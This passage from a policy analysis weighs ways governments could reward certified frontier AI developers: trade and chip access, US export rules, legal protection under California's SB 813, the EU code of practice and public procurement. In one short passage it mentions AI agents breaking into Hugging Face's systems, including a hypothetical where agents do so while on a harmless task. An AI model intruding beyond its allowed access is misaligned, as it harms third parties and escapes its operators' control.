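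Member countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries. Governments often fail to punish a partner that breaks an agreement, because they would lose trade and each hopes that another will do it. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement of the bans a condition of certification. A country that kept buying the banned goods would lose its own certificate, and so would lose more by ignoring the ban than by enforcing it. They admit that if one important market left, others could follow until only a weaker, voluntary agreement remained.

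Shipping already works in a similar way. The International Maritime Organization audits how well countries supervise their ships, and ports can detain or turn away ships from a country that falls short. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure money laundering well, so the increase shows that governments changed their laws but is much weaker evidence that criminals changed their behaviour.

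Certifying countries protects trade secrets, because a developer shows its training methods only to its own government. A small country without expert staff could ask the international body to inspect firms on its behalf. But a government may be lenient with a national champion, and an auditor who sees only the regulator's files may not notice.

The import ban would be very hard to apply as written. A car might contain a chip designed with one AI model, software written with another and a manual translated by a third, and a customs officer inspecting the car would see no sign of this. Trager and colleagues point to methods for marking digital files and tracing them through a supply chain, but a ban on every product made with the help of AI would soon cover most of world trade. A narrower rule, covering only the sale of frontier AI services, would be easier to enforce because few companies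 sell them.

A country's certificate should also be limited to the quality of its regulator. An international body could reasonably certify that the regulator has legal powers, staff and a record of using them, but not that every model from the country is safe, because good test results are weak evidence of safety.

### Chips as the reward

Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical, expensive and made in very few places. According to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), the United States and allied democracies accounted for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90% of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, made the machines needed to print them.

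O'Keefe proposes that these countries use their position to found an agreement with three commitments. Each member would regulate its own frontier developers to a common safety standard. Members that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. All members would withhold chips and large amounts of cloud computing from non-members that might undercut the first two commitments. Members could expel a country that stopped complying, and that country would then lose access to frontier hardware and software.

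Sharing the benefits gives countries without a frontier developer a reason to join. O'Keefe lists cheap access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity and cash as possible benefits. He also warns that a country might collect chips or model weights and then leave. Access over the internet avoids this because the provider can switch it off. But that may make a cautious government unwilling to rely on it to run hospitals or collect taxes.

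*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) ties chips to certification more directly. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars members from exporting nuclear material to states that lack international safeguards. Under the paper's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would likewise sell large quantities of the newest AI chips only to countries whose regulatory systems an International AI Agency had certified.

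He would introduce the agreement in four stages:

1. Chip makers and sellers record who owns each advanced chip. Reports from six large companies would be enough to start the register.
2. Auditors check the register at random, and the last recorded owner answers for a missing chip.
3. New chips carry security features. For example, a chip can reply to a coded signal, and the delay in its reply gives a limit on how far away it is. A chip that should be in Europe but is in China would answer too late.
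4. Members withhold the newest chips from countries without a certificate.

The restriction would be narrow, since Belfield estimates that these chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. It would also remain effective over time, because chips go out of date within a few years and a country cannot stockpile a long supply.

Belfield suggests the same condition for companies, under which a government could let a developer accumulate advanced chips only if it followed the national rules. But a developer that cannot get chips cannot train a frontier model, so this certificate would in effect be a licence. To remain a reward, the scheme would have to leave uncertified developers some legal way to buy chips, perhaps later or at a higher price.

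Later events have weakened some of Belfield's replies to objections. He judged in 2024 that chip smuggling was fairly small, but in November 2026 the US government extended licence requirements to five more countries because it saw a higher than normal risk that chips sent there would be diverted. He also argued that his agreement would treat China better than existing controls, which offered it no route to advanced chips. Since then, as Baker McKenzie describes, the United States has begun to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue. Because the US now sells this access for money, it has less to offer China in return for safety.

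The approach also assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield says better algorithms, or training spread across many small sites, would make his proposals much less compelling.

### What the United States has tried with chips

In October 2024 the United States created something close to a certificate for data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, extended its "validated end-user" programme for trusted foreign buyers to data centres in certain countries. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a data centre had to meet strict requirements in advance, including for physical security and cybersecurity. American exporters could then ship chips to it under one general authorisation, without applying for a licence each time. This gave the approved company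 faster and more certain access to chips.

Three months later the Biden administration made this route part of a much larger system, the AI diffusion rule. The rule sorted countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Close allies faced almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia remained cut off, and most countries fell in between. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* puts the allocation for each middle country at around 50,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, an advanced chip at the time.

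A company could exceed its country's allocation by becoming a validated end user, but the type of status it could get depended on its nationality. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes a "universal" status, which let companies from the United States and certain allied countries build data centres in most of the world under one authorisation. A "national" status, open to companies from any country not under an arms embargo, covered only specified locations. A company from the middle group could therefore get only national status, however careful it was.

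BIS never enforced the rule. Companies would generally have had to comply from 15 May 2025 (Hogan Lovells, 2025), but on 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg). BIS took another 18 months to rescind it formally. During that time, the Government Accountability Office decided that the announcement was itself a rule, which could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Holland & Knight (2026) expected the decision to have little practical effect but thought it added to the confusion.

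The replacement came into force on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it abolished the data-centre validated end-user route along with the diffusion rule. It also removed the controls on exporting the weights of the most advanced models. A company that had spent $30M on security to qualify would have lost the advantage after about two years. Developers deciding whether to pay for a certificate will remember this, so a trade reward needs a fixed minimum term that a new administration cannot easily cut short.

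Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold is about 750 H100s. Exporters already needed licences for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS can designate more countries and will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

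American companies get better terms. In the five added countries, recipients with US headquarters need no licence for these chips, though Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says they must report monthly. A separate arrangement for the United Arab Emirates exempts certain preapproved entities.

The US government promotes AI exports as well as restricting them. An executive order of July 2025 set up a programme that offers federal loans and other support for packages of American chips, models and applications for foreign buyers. Each package must include measures to secure its models, but the order does not require a certificate of responsible development.

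### Security, alignment and safety

None of these American arrangements rewards a developer for testing its models for dangerous abilities, reporting incidents or delaying an unsafe release. The validated end-user route came closest, because its security standards would have made model weights harder to steal, which is part of the fifth draft criterion set out earlier. But a developer could have met those standards and still released a model that helped people make a pathogen.

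The November rule depends even less on conduct. Suppose a Malaysian developer meets every draft criterion and an American one in the same city meets none. The Malaysian developer needs a licence for its chips, while the American one only has to file monthly reports. BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so an official could consider good safety practices, but the developer has no published standard to meet and no promise of a better result.

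In announcing the rule, BIS (2026) gave a different purpose, which was to stop restricted countries from renting overseas the computing power they may not import. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended safeguards for data centres in the Gulf so that the host countries would not overtake the United States in computing. These security aims are coherent, but they also show how political alignment can become the main condition of membership. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) celebrates Israel and Qatar joining the same American-led framework within 48 hours in January 2026, and presents AI as a diplomatic achievement.

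A government could add a safety condition to rules like these. It could promise certified developers of any nationality a decision on a chip licence within 30 days, while keeping the security checks on who would use the chips. Certification would then speed up the decision without changing the test of whether a buyer is safe to supply.

### What trusted traders receive

For about 25 years, customs agencies have offered companies faster border handling in return for good conduct. The US Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT) began in November 2001. Importers, carriers and other cargo businesses apply voluntarily, describing how they screen staff, seal containers, protect their computers and check their business partners. US Customs and Border Protection reviews the application, visits the applicant to verify it, and repeats the check at least every four years. Members get fewer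 inspections, go to the front of the queue for those they do get, and can use special lanes at the Canadian and Mexican borders.

The European Union has certified "authorised economic operators" since 2008. An applicant must have a good record on customs and tax, reliable accounts, sound finances and competent staff. A company that wants the security version must also protect its premises and cargo. The benefits include fewer checks and priority treatment. Applicants normally have to be established in the EU, but agreements with the United States, Japan, China and others let customs officers on each side take the other's checks into account.

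Large traders dominate C-TPAT. Its more than 11,000 members are a small fraction of the businesses that bring goods into the United States, but account for over half of imports by value. A company that moves thousands of containers a year can spread the cost of joining over all of them, and probably already had guards and cameras to prevent theft. Much of what the programme rewards may therefore be security that companies would have had without it.

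The early history of the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT) shows the risk of rewarding companies before verifying their claims. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office found that customs officials were reducing inspections for importers based on their written applications, although officials had verified only about a tenth of the members. Congress responded in 2006 by setting deadlines for verification and creating three tiers of importer, so that companies whose security had been checked could receive greater benefits than those that had only filed an application.

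Officials later struggled to show that members received the promised benefits. When the Government Accountability Office reviewed the programme again in 2017, it found the agency's data on inspections and waiting times too unreliable to measure them. The European Court of Auditors judged the EU programme in 2023 to be solid but unevenly implemented. Attacks on cargo are so rare that it is hard to prove either programme prevents terrorism.

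The agreements between customs agencies are the most useful part to copy for AI. If Britain, Japan and the United States each accepted the others' certificates, a developer would need one full examination instead of three, which would matter a great deal because there are so few assessors. Each government would then depend on the weakest certifier in the group, so each would need the right to inspect the others' work and to suspend recognition.

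### Climate clubs and the price of staying out

In a 2015 paper on climate policy, the economist William Nordhaus explained how a trade penalty can keep countries in a voluntary agreement. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, but the benefit is spread across the world, so every country would prefer the others to act. Nordhaus proposed a club whose members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much pollution the goods had caused.

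He tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no significant club survived. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few percent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $100, participation was well short of full even with a 10% tariff.

If a country cuts emissions in proportion to the carbon price P, starting with the cheapest cuts, each ton cut costs about P/2 on average, so the total cost is proportional to P². Doubling the carbon price therefore makes membership four times as expensive, while the tariff outside the club costs the same. This makes a moderate standard much easier for a club to enforce than a demanding one.

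Suppose, with invented figures, that a country exports $20B of AI services a year to club members. If it stays outside, those services face a 5% charge. If its exporters absorb the whole charge and sell as much as before, they lose $1B a year. Adopting the club's safety rules would cost $300M, so the country gains $700M by joining. Any charge above 1.5% would be enough to persuade it. These are the results if the circumstances change:

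| Case | Yearly loss outside the club | Yearly cost of joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20B of exports to members | $1B | $300M | Join |
| The same exports, but customers absorb 60% of the charge | $400M | $300M | Join |
| The same exports, but a stricter standard | $1B | $1.2B | Stay out |
| A small club that buys only $4B | $200M | $300M | Stay out |
| A developer that serves only its own country | $0 | $300M | Stay out |

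The fourth case shows why such a club is hard to start. This country joins only when members buy more than $6B of its services, so the founders must include at least one very large market. After that, each new member raises the cost of staying out for the remaining countries.

Adding members cannot solve the last case, in which a government builds frontier AI for its own army or police and so sells no AI that the club could tax. Nordhaus's uniform tariff would still apply to the country's other exports. If it sold members $60B of cars and clothing, a 0.5% tariff would cost it $300M. But that would draw carmakers and clothing workers into a dispute about AI, and their government might retaliate, which Nordhaus assumes no country does.

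A charge of this size also makes a false certificate very valuable. A government could pass the required law for $20M, never enforce it and save its exporters $1B. The club would have to check both the laws and their enforcement, and be willing to suspend an important trading partner.

### What trade law allows

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require most-favoured-nation treatment, which means that a member offering better terms to one country must generally offer them to every other member. The rule applies to goods under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and to services under a separate treaty. Charging 5% on AI services from some countries and nothing on identical services from others would break the rule unless an exception applied. Free trade agreements are an exception, but they must cover most trade between the partners, so an agreement about AI alone would not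 qualify.

WTO rules also allow governments to restrict trade to protect life and health. Trager and colleagues believe that the import and export controls they propose could be justified on this ground. WTO judges would ask how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how severely it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Preventing catastrophe is plainly important, but a club would have more trouble with the last question, because a complaining country could propose that members test each imported model regardless of its origin.

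The US–Shrimp case of 1998 is the best guide to how such a scheme could fail. An American law banned shrimp imports from countries that did not require their fishing boats to use devices that let sea turtles escape the nets. The United States certified countries, much as Trager and colleagues propose. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban.

The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles could justify a trade restriction, but ruled against the way the United States had applied its restriction on shrimp imports. US officials required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme, even where a different one might suit local conditions. They refused shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boat that caught it had used the required device. They negotiated seriously with some countries but not with the complainants, and gave some countries three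 years to adapt and others four months. Countries that were denied certification got no proper hearing and no written reasons.

The United States then revised its guidelines to accept foreign programmes that were comparably effective, and kept negotiating. Malaysia challenged the revised guidelines and lost in 2001. A government can therefore make market access depend on another country's regulation, provided it accepts different methods that work equally well, gives everyone a fair chance to qualify, and explains its refusals.

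The complaint about shrimp from properly equipped boats matters most for AI. It suggests that a careful developer in an uncertified country should be able to qualify on its own. That would be fairer to the developer but would weaken the pressure on its government. Suppose one company accounts for $18B of the $20B of exports in the earlier example and gets its own certificate. The charge then applies to only $2B of exports and costs the country $100M a year, so its government no longer has a reason to spend $300M on regulation. The club could limit this effect by making company certificates temporary, or by charging those companies the full cost of having international inspectors do the work their own regulator should have done.

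Governments can also invoke national security. GATT lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each government judges this for itself. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, and held that it could examine whether an emergency existed. American chip controls rely on security arguments, but a reward for good safety testing would be harder to justify that way, especially if officials gave it to allies that were careless about safety.

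Trager and colleagues also expect international standards to help, because WTO rules favour technical requirements for goods when those requirements follow such standards. But the Appellate Body has held that the body that sets an international standard must be open to all WTO members, so a standard written by a dozen allies who admit others by invitation would not count.

Losing a World Trade Organization (WTO) case might change little in practice. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can often block the ruling by appealing. The more serious restraint is that a country that objects to the trade terms can impose charges of its own.

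### Countries left outside

A club of friendly countries would leave some of the risk unaddressed. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation, share chips among trusted partners and restrict access for adversaries. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, replies that an engineered disease or an uncontrolled AI system would not stop at the coalition's borders. Inspectors need access to the sources of danger, which may be outside the coalition, and countries are less likely to obey rules they had no part in writing. He adds that decisions made elsewhere could badly harm many developing countries because they have weak health systems and poor cyber defences.

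This objection is stronger for AI than for climate. A climate club of countries responsible for half the world's emissions reduces warming when its members cut emissions, but even if half the countries with frontier developers regulate them well, one developer in another country can still cause a catastrophe.

Supporters of clubs reply that a small group can start sooner. Trager and colleagues note that allies share sensitive information more readily. They would let a club set strict standards while a wider body enforced basic ones. O'Keefe would admit most countries willing to accept the terms, though he leaves open whether to include non-democratic governments. Belfield expects a list of 5 to 10 companies would cover frontier development, so an agreement would not need nearly 200 countries to be useful.

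Given that last reply, which countries join matters more than how many. A club that included the United States and China would cover most of the companies on such a list. One that left out China would have to rely on denying it chips, and China is building its own chip industry in response. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes confining advanced AI to a small club of American allies as one extreme of the available policies, and calls it a strategy of control. Such a plan might slow a rival's developers, but it gives them no reason to be careful.

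Ryan acknowledges that inspections among rivals are difficult. Negotiators spent years on a system for checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. He concludes that governments should start developing inspection methods early, and he wants the most dangerous systems certified by a body with wider legitimacy than any coalition has. He does not say what governments should do if rivals again refuse to let inspectors in.

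A club could still offer its reward to rivals on published terms. A non-allied country would need to be able to read the criteria, meet them and know what it would receive. Members could exclude military technology and offer market access or monitored computing, which they could withdraw if the country stopped complying. Eligibility could not depend on where a company is headquartered, because a developer cannot change its origin by improving its safety testing.

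## Offering legal protection, public contracts or lighter supervision

A legislature can protect certified developers in its own courts without drawing on the budget, as a tax credit does, or depending on other governments, as trade terms do. It can also tell officials to buy from these developers first or inspect them less. These rewards have gone further in law than tax or trade rewards, partly because nobody has to pay the developer. The European Union promises simpler supervision to developers that sign its code of practice, and a California law of September 2026 affects how courts treat AI audits.

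These rewards still have downsides. Legal protection leaves some injured people to bear their own losses. A purchasing preference can make taxpayers pay more for the same service, and lighter supervision may leave a regulator unaware of a problem. Legislators can easily underestimate these downsides because none of them appears as a line in a budget.

### Protection from lawsuits over misuse

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes rewarding certified developers with protection from tort claims, which are civil lawsuits seeking compensation for harm. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the AI policy group behind California's SB 813. A government commission would license several private certifiers, and each would publish its own technical standards for safety and security. A developer could opt in by choosing a certifier and passing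 a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue it in tort over harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the certifier could withdraw it if the developer stopped meeting the standards. If a criminal used a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the family could still sue the criminal, who probably could not pay. The family could not sue the developer for ordinary negligence, such as missing a weakness that a reasonably careful company would have found. They would have to prove recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, for example that the developer knew its safeguard had failed and hid this from the certifier.

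The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so it would not apply to the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI was running the agents itself. If a customer had given the same agents a harmless task and they had broken in anyway, it would be much less clear whether anyone had misused them. A statute would have to settle such cases, which will become more common as customers give agents more freedom.

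Ball argues that AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company just because the criminal used a phone, and almost any human activity could involve AI. He says lawsuits also tend to target whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up sold using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Anthropic would be the easiest company for someone harmed by Manus to sue, even if Anthropic had contributed little to the harm. He also worries that judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first real safety standards, in whatever order cases reached them.

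Two of his comparisons weaken his case. He acknowledges that many of the industries with this kind of protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, whereas his scheme is voluntary. He also notes that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with an estimated 85% under the US vaccine injury programme. But that programme pays people who can no longer easily sue, and his proposal includes no such fund. A government could add a fund and charge certified developers for it, which would answer much of the objection but make the reward less valuable.

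He does offer weaker versions. The protection could apply in full only below a set number of deaths or, say, $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, courts could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless someone showed otherwise, or the protection could end. Ending it there would keep developers liable for the disasters that frontier safety policy is mainly meant to prevent, though a developer still can't pay more than it has.

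### What the protection is worth, and to whom

Legal protection is worth most to the developers that expect to pay the most in damages. Suppose, with invented figures, that the careful firm from the first section has a 2% chance each year of a misuse disaster that does $5B of damage. If the victims have a 40% chance of proving ordinary negligence, the firm's expected liability is $40M a year. The careless firm has a 4% chance of the same disaster, and its victims have a 60% chance of winning, so its expected liability is $120M a year.

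Meeting the standard costs the careful firm $30M and the careless firm $90M. If full legal protection removes the expected bill, the careful firm gains $10M by joining and the careless firm gains $30M. A tax credit of $50M would not have persuaded the careless firm to join.

Victims do worse under the scheme. Before it, the two firms cause expected damage of $300M a year and pay $160M of it in compensation, leaving victims with $140M of losses. Suppose certification makes the careless firm as safe as the careful one. Expected damage falls to $200M a year, but victims now bear all of it, so their uncompensated losses rise by $60M a year.

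Careless firms also gain the most from a false certificate. The exception for deceit helps because injured people have a strong reason to look for deceit, and courts can make a developer hand over its internal documents. In effect, the victims' lawyers provide a second check on the certifier, but only after someone has been hurt, and only if the victims can afford a difficult case.

Ball adds a safeguard against lenient certifiers. If the commission revoked a certifier's licence for negligence, all its clients would lose their protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid certifiers that also accepted reckless companies. He calls this a blunt instrument. It would also punish careful developers, which gives a government with few certifiers another reason to hesitate to revoke a licence. Ball leaves open whether the people whose injuries exposed the negligence could then sue.

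### How SB 813 changed

In March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney rewrote California's SB 813 to propose a scheme close to the one above. The state attorney general would designate private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. The legal protection shrank in later versions of the bill, which appear in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and the legislature's own analyses.

| Version | Effect in an injury or damage case |
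|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Certification is an "affirmative defense to liability", except for intentional misconduct |
| 1 May 2025 | Certification creates a "rebuttable presumption that the developer exercised reasonable care" |
| 5 January 2026 | None |
| Committee amendments, 1 July 2026 | An audit to a published standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case |
| Act signed 9 September 2026 | Almost the same wording, for an audit to a standard "identified" under the Act |

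An affirmative defence lets a defendant win even if the other side proves that the defendant was careless. The March version was broader than Ball's proposal. It applied to more than misuse by customers, and it protected reckless and grossly negligent companies as long as they had not intended the harm. It also covered companies that used a certified model, not only those that made it. The law firm Pillsbury told clients that certification could be a "strategic asset" that brought legal protection and a better reputation.

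The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that puts certified self-driving software in its vehicles despite noticing serious safety problems. If a vehicle killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The committee's staff also expected companies to avoid examining certified products too closely, because knowing of a danger might later help prove intent.

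Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who bring such cases, argued that courts could already consider whether a developer had followed good safety standards, and that victims should not lose their rights because a certifier's standards were poor. Three advocacy groups, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, asked McNerney to remove the protection completely. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, an industry group, also opposed the bill, for different reasons. The Chamber thought the criteria were vague and the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise. TechNet wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies. Both worried that industry would have too little say. Neither trade group backed the protection, even though their members might have benefited from it.

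McNerney agreed to replace the defence with the presumption, which would protect only developers. A victim could defeat it with any admissible evidence that the court found "contrary to the presumption". The change probably removed most of the reward, since people who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway. According to the legislation tracker Plural Policy, a Senate committee held the bill on 23 May 2025. The California Senate Appropriations Committee had warned in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) that designating certifiers could significantly increase the justice department's workload, and that the courts might also face higher costs.

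The bill returned in January 2026 without liability protection. A new state commission would designate the certifiers, now called IVOs. In the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), TechNet complains that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". The complaint is fair, since a developer would pay for a certificate and get little beyond a better reputation.

The clause on audits came from amendments that McNerney accepted in the Assembly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) attributes the clause to feedback from interested groups but doesn't name them. The clause closely resembles what Consumer Attorneys had said in 2025 about how courts already treat safety standards. The Chamber also objected that a seven-person commission could not know enough to set standards for every use of AI. The final Act has no commission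 and gives the work to the state's Government Operations Agency, with working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

### What the California Act still offers

The Act has no certificate for developers or models. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency designates auditors, but no developer has to hire one. The agency must also publish a statement that its requirements and criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney). But the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for choosing IVOs, so there may be no IVOs before then.

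A developer that pays for an audit gets very little legal protection. A judge or jury can consider the audit, but they could probably have done so without the Act. The clause also refers only to whether an audit "has been performed", not to its result. Victims could use a critical audit to show that the developer knew about a problem, so a cautious lawyer might advise against having an audit. If a good audit reduced the victims' chance of winning against the careful firm from 40% to 38%, it would save the firm $2M a year, far less than the $30M cost of meeting the standard.

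The Senate passed the January version by 31 votes to 7 and approved the final one by 37 to 0. Other parts of the bill also changed, so the votes do not prove that removing the reward won support. They do suggest a practical difficulty, because protection strong enough to interest developers leaves victims worse off, and victims have organised advocates.

A state also controls only its own law. TechNet pointed to an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and warned that companies could face conflicting standards. A strong defence in California would not help a developer sued by victims under another state's law. Ball prefers a federal scheme partly for this reason.

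### Simpler supervision under the EU code

The EU's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. They must document their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

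In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts had drafted. Its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security describe in detail how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has promised to focus its supervision on whether the signatory keeps its commitments under the Code.

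Companies that do not sign the Code have the same duties, but must show that they comply by other adequate means, for example by comparing their practices with the Code and explaining any differences. The Commission has warned them to expect more requests for information. Fines for either group can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the Commission takes a signatory's commitments into account when it sets the amount. A formal European standard could create a legal presumption that a company complies, but the Code does not.

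The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. None was a Chinese developer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

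The Commission promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. It gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026. There are no known fines against signatories or companies that refused to sign, and outsiders rarely see the Commission's requests for information, so it is still unclear whether the Commission supervises Meta more closely than OpenAI, or treats xAI differently for different chapters.

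Signing the Code is also weaker evidence than a certificate because nobody examines the company first. But the scheme has an advantage over a purely voluntary one, because a developer that refuses the reward still has to obey the law. The EU rewards developers only for using a method that regulators already know how to check.

The Voluntary Protection Programs of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) go further by excusing approved workplaces from routine inspections. Arbel notes that these workplaces have injury rates about 50% below industry averages. However, a workplace generally needs a below-average rate to qualify for the top level, so this figure does not show how many injuries the programme prevents. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that some workplaces had stayed in the programme even though serious safety failings had contributed to deaths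 there.

Frontier AI is a poor candidate for fewer inspections, because a clean record over a few years is weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. Reducing duplicate paperwork would be safer. A regulator could accept one audit report for several purposes and keep the right to inspect a developer at any time.

### Public contracts and official honours

Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" for developers that show leadership in safety. Members would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, streamlined regulatory compliance and access to government data for safety research. He does not specify how much priority members would get or how officials would judge leadership.

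Some of these benefits carry more risk than others. Data for safety research could cost little to provide and be directly useful. Faster security clearances could help a developer win defence work, but testing models well doesn't show that a developer's employees can keep secrets. A charter could move members to the front of the queue for clearances while keeping the checks on their staff just as thorough.

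A government can consider only certified suppliers, or it can give them an advantage when it compares bids. US agencies already take the first approach to cloud computing, where they generally use services that have passed FedRAMP, a federal security review. The review covers how well a service protects government information but does not test whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

Dutch public buyers use the second approach for climate policy. Under the CO₂ Performance Ladder, a company that commits to a higher level of carbon management can have its bid treated as if it were cheaper. If an AI buyer gave certified developers a 5% advantage, a certified developer's $104M bid would count as $98.8M and beat an uncertified rival's $100M bid. The government would pay $4M more, and the winner's reward would be its profit on the contract. If every bidder held a certificate, the preference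 would cost the government nothing and would not affect who won. This makes it less wasteful than the buyer's tax credit, which costs most when everyone qualifies.

No government is known to give frontier developers a similar preference for certified safety. A 2024 California bill, SB 892, would have required the state to write a standard for buying automated decision systems and barred agencies from buying any until it was ready. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because parts of it would have disrupted computer modernisation and raised costs. The January 2026 version of SB 813 would have directed the new commission to recommend purchasing requirements for AI that protected public health and safety. By June, the bill still included the commission but not this duty.

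Public contracts may also be too small a part of a developer's sales to change its behaviour. If certification costs $30M a year and the developer earns a 20% profit on government work, it must win an extra $150M of contracts a year to cover the cost. A larger preference for certified developers could bring in that much work, but it would also give agencies a stronger reason to buy an expensive or unsuitable model. Agencies should still compare how well the models do the job.

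Arbel would also reward developers with prestige, through a public safety leaderboard and a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year. He cites the Baldrige award for business quality, which carries no cash prize, and an official analysis that put its benefits at about 820 times its costs. The ratio is that high mainly because awards cost little to run, and it is weak evidence that a medal would change how AI developers behave. He also believes companies cannot easily game prestige. But a leaderboard based on ordinary safety benchmarks would be easy to game, because many of those benchmarks track general ability.

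### Comparing the rewards

The judgements in this table are rough, and they assume that the certificate is accurate.

| Reward | Value to the developer | Who bears the cost | Ease of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tax credit | Modest, and less if the developer makes a loss | Taxpayers | Easy for future years; past credits need clawback |
| Buyer's tax credit | Potentially very large, because it grows with sales | Taxpayers | Awkward, because customers lose money too |
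| Access to foreign markets | Large for exporters, none for a developer that sells only at home | Excluded sellers, and customers who pay more | Difficult, because other governments may retaliate |
| Advanced chips | Very large while chips are scarce | Chip makers that lose sales, and excluded buyers | Easy for future deliveries, hard for chips already delivered |
| Faster border handling | Small | Customs agencies | Easy |
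| Strong protection from lawsuits | Large, especially for developers likely to lose in court | Injured people | Easy for future harm, harder for harm already done |
| An audit as evidence in court | Small, and a bad audit could hurt | The developer, which pays for the audit | Courts can simply give it little weight |
| Simpler supervision | Small to moderate | The regulator, and the public if it misses something | Easy, because officials can resume normal checks |
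| Preference in public contracts | Depends on how much the government buys | Taxpayers and losing bidders | Easy before a contract, harder once an agency relies on the model |
| Official honours | Mostly reputation and recruitment | Taxpayers, but very little | Easy in law, though embarrassing for officials |

Simpler supervision and a small preference in public contracts are the best rewards to try first. Officials can offer them without taking away anyone's right to sue, and can stop offering them if the certifier proves unreliable. Governments should not offer strong legal protection until they have a certifier they trust and a fund to compensate victims.

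Before an agency signs a contract, it should also plan for the supplier losing its certificate. If thousands of officials use one model every day, the agency may keep buying it even without the certificate because switching would be too disruptive. The contract could require the developer to help move the work to another supplier within 90 days. The agency would have to test that alternative in advance, which would add to the cost of the preference.

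## Testing whether the scheme shuts out rivals

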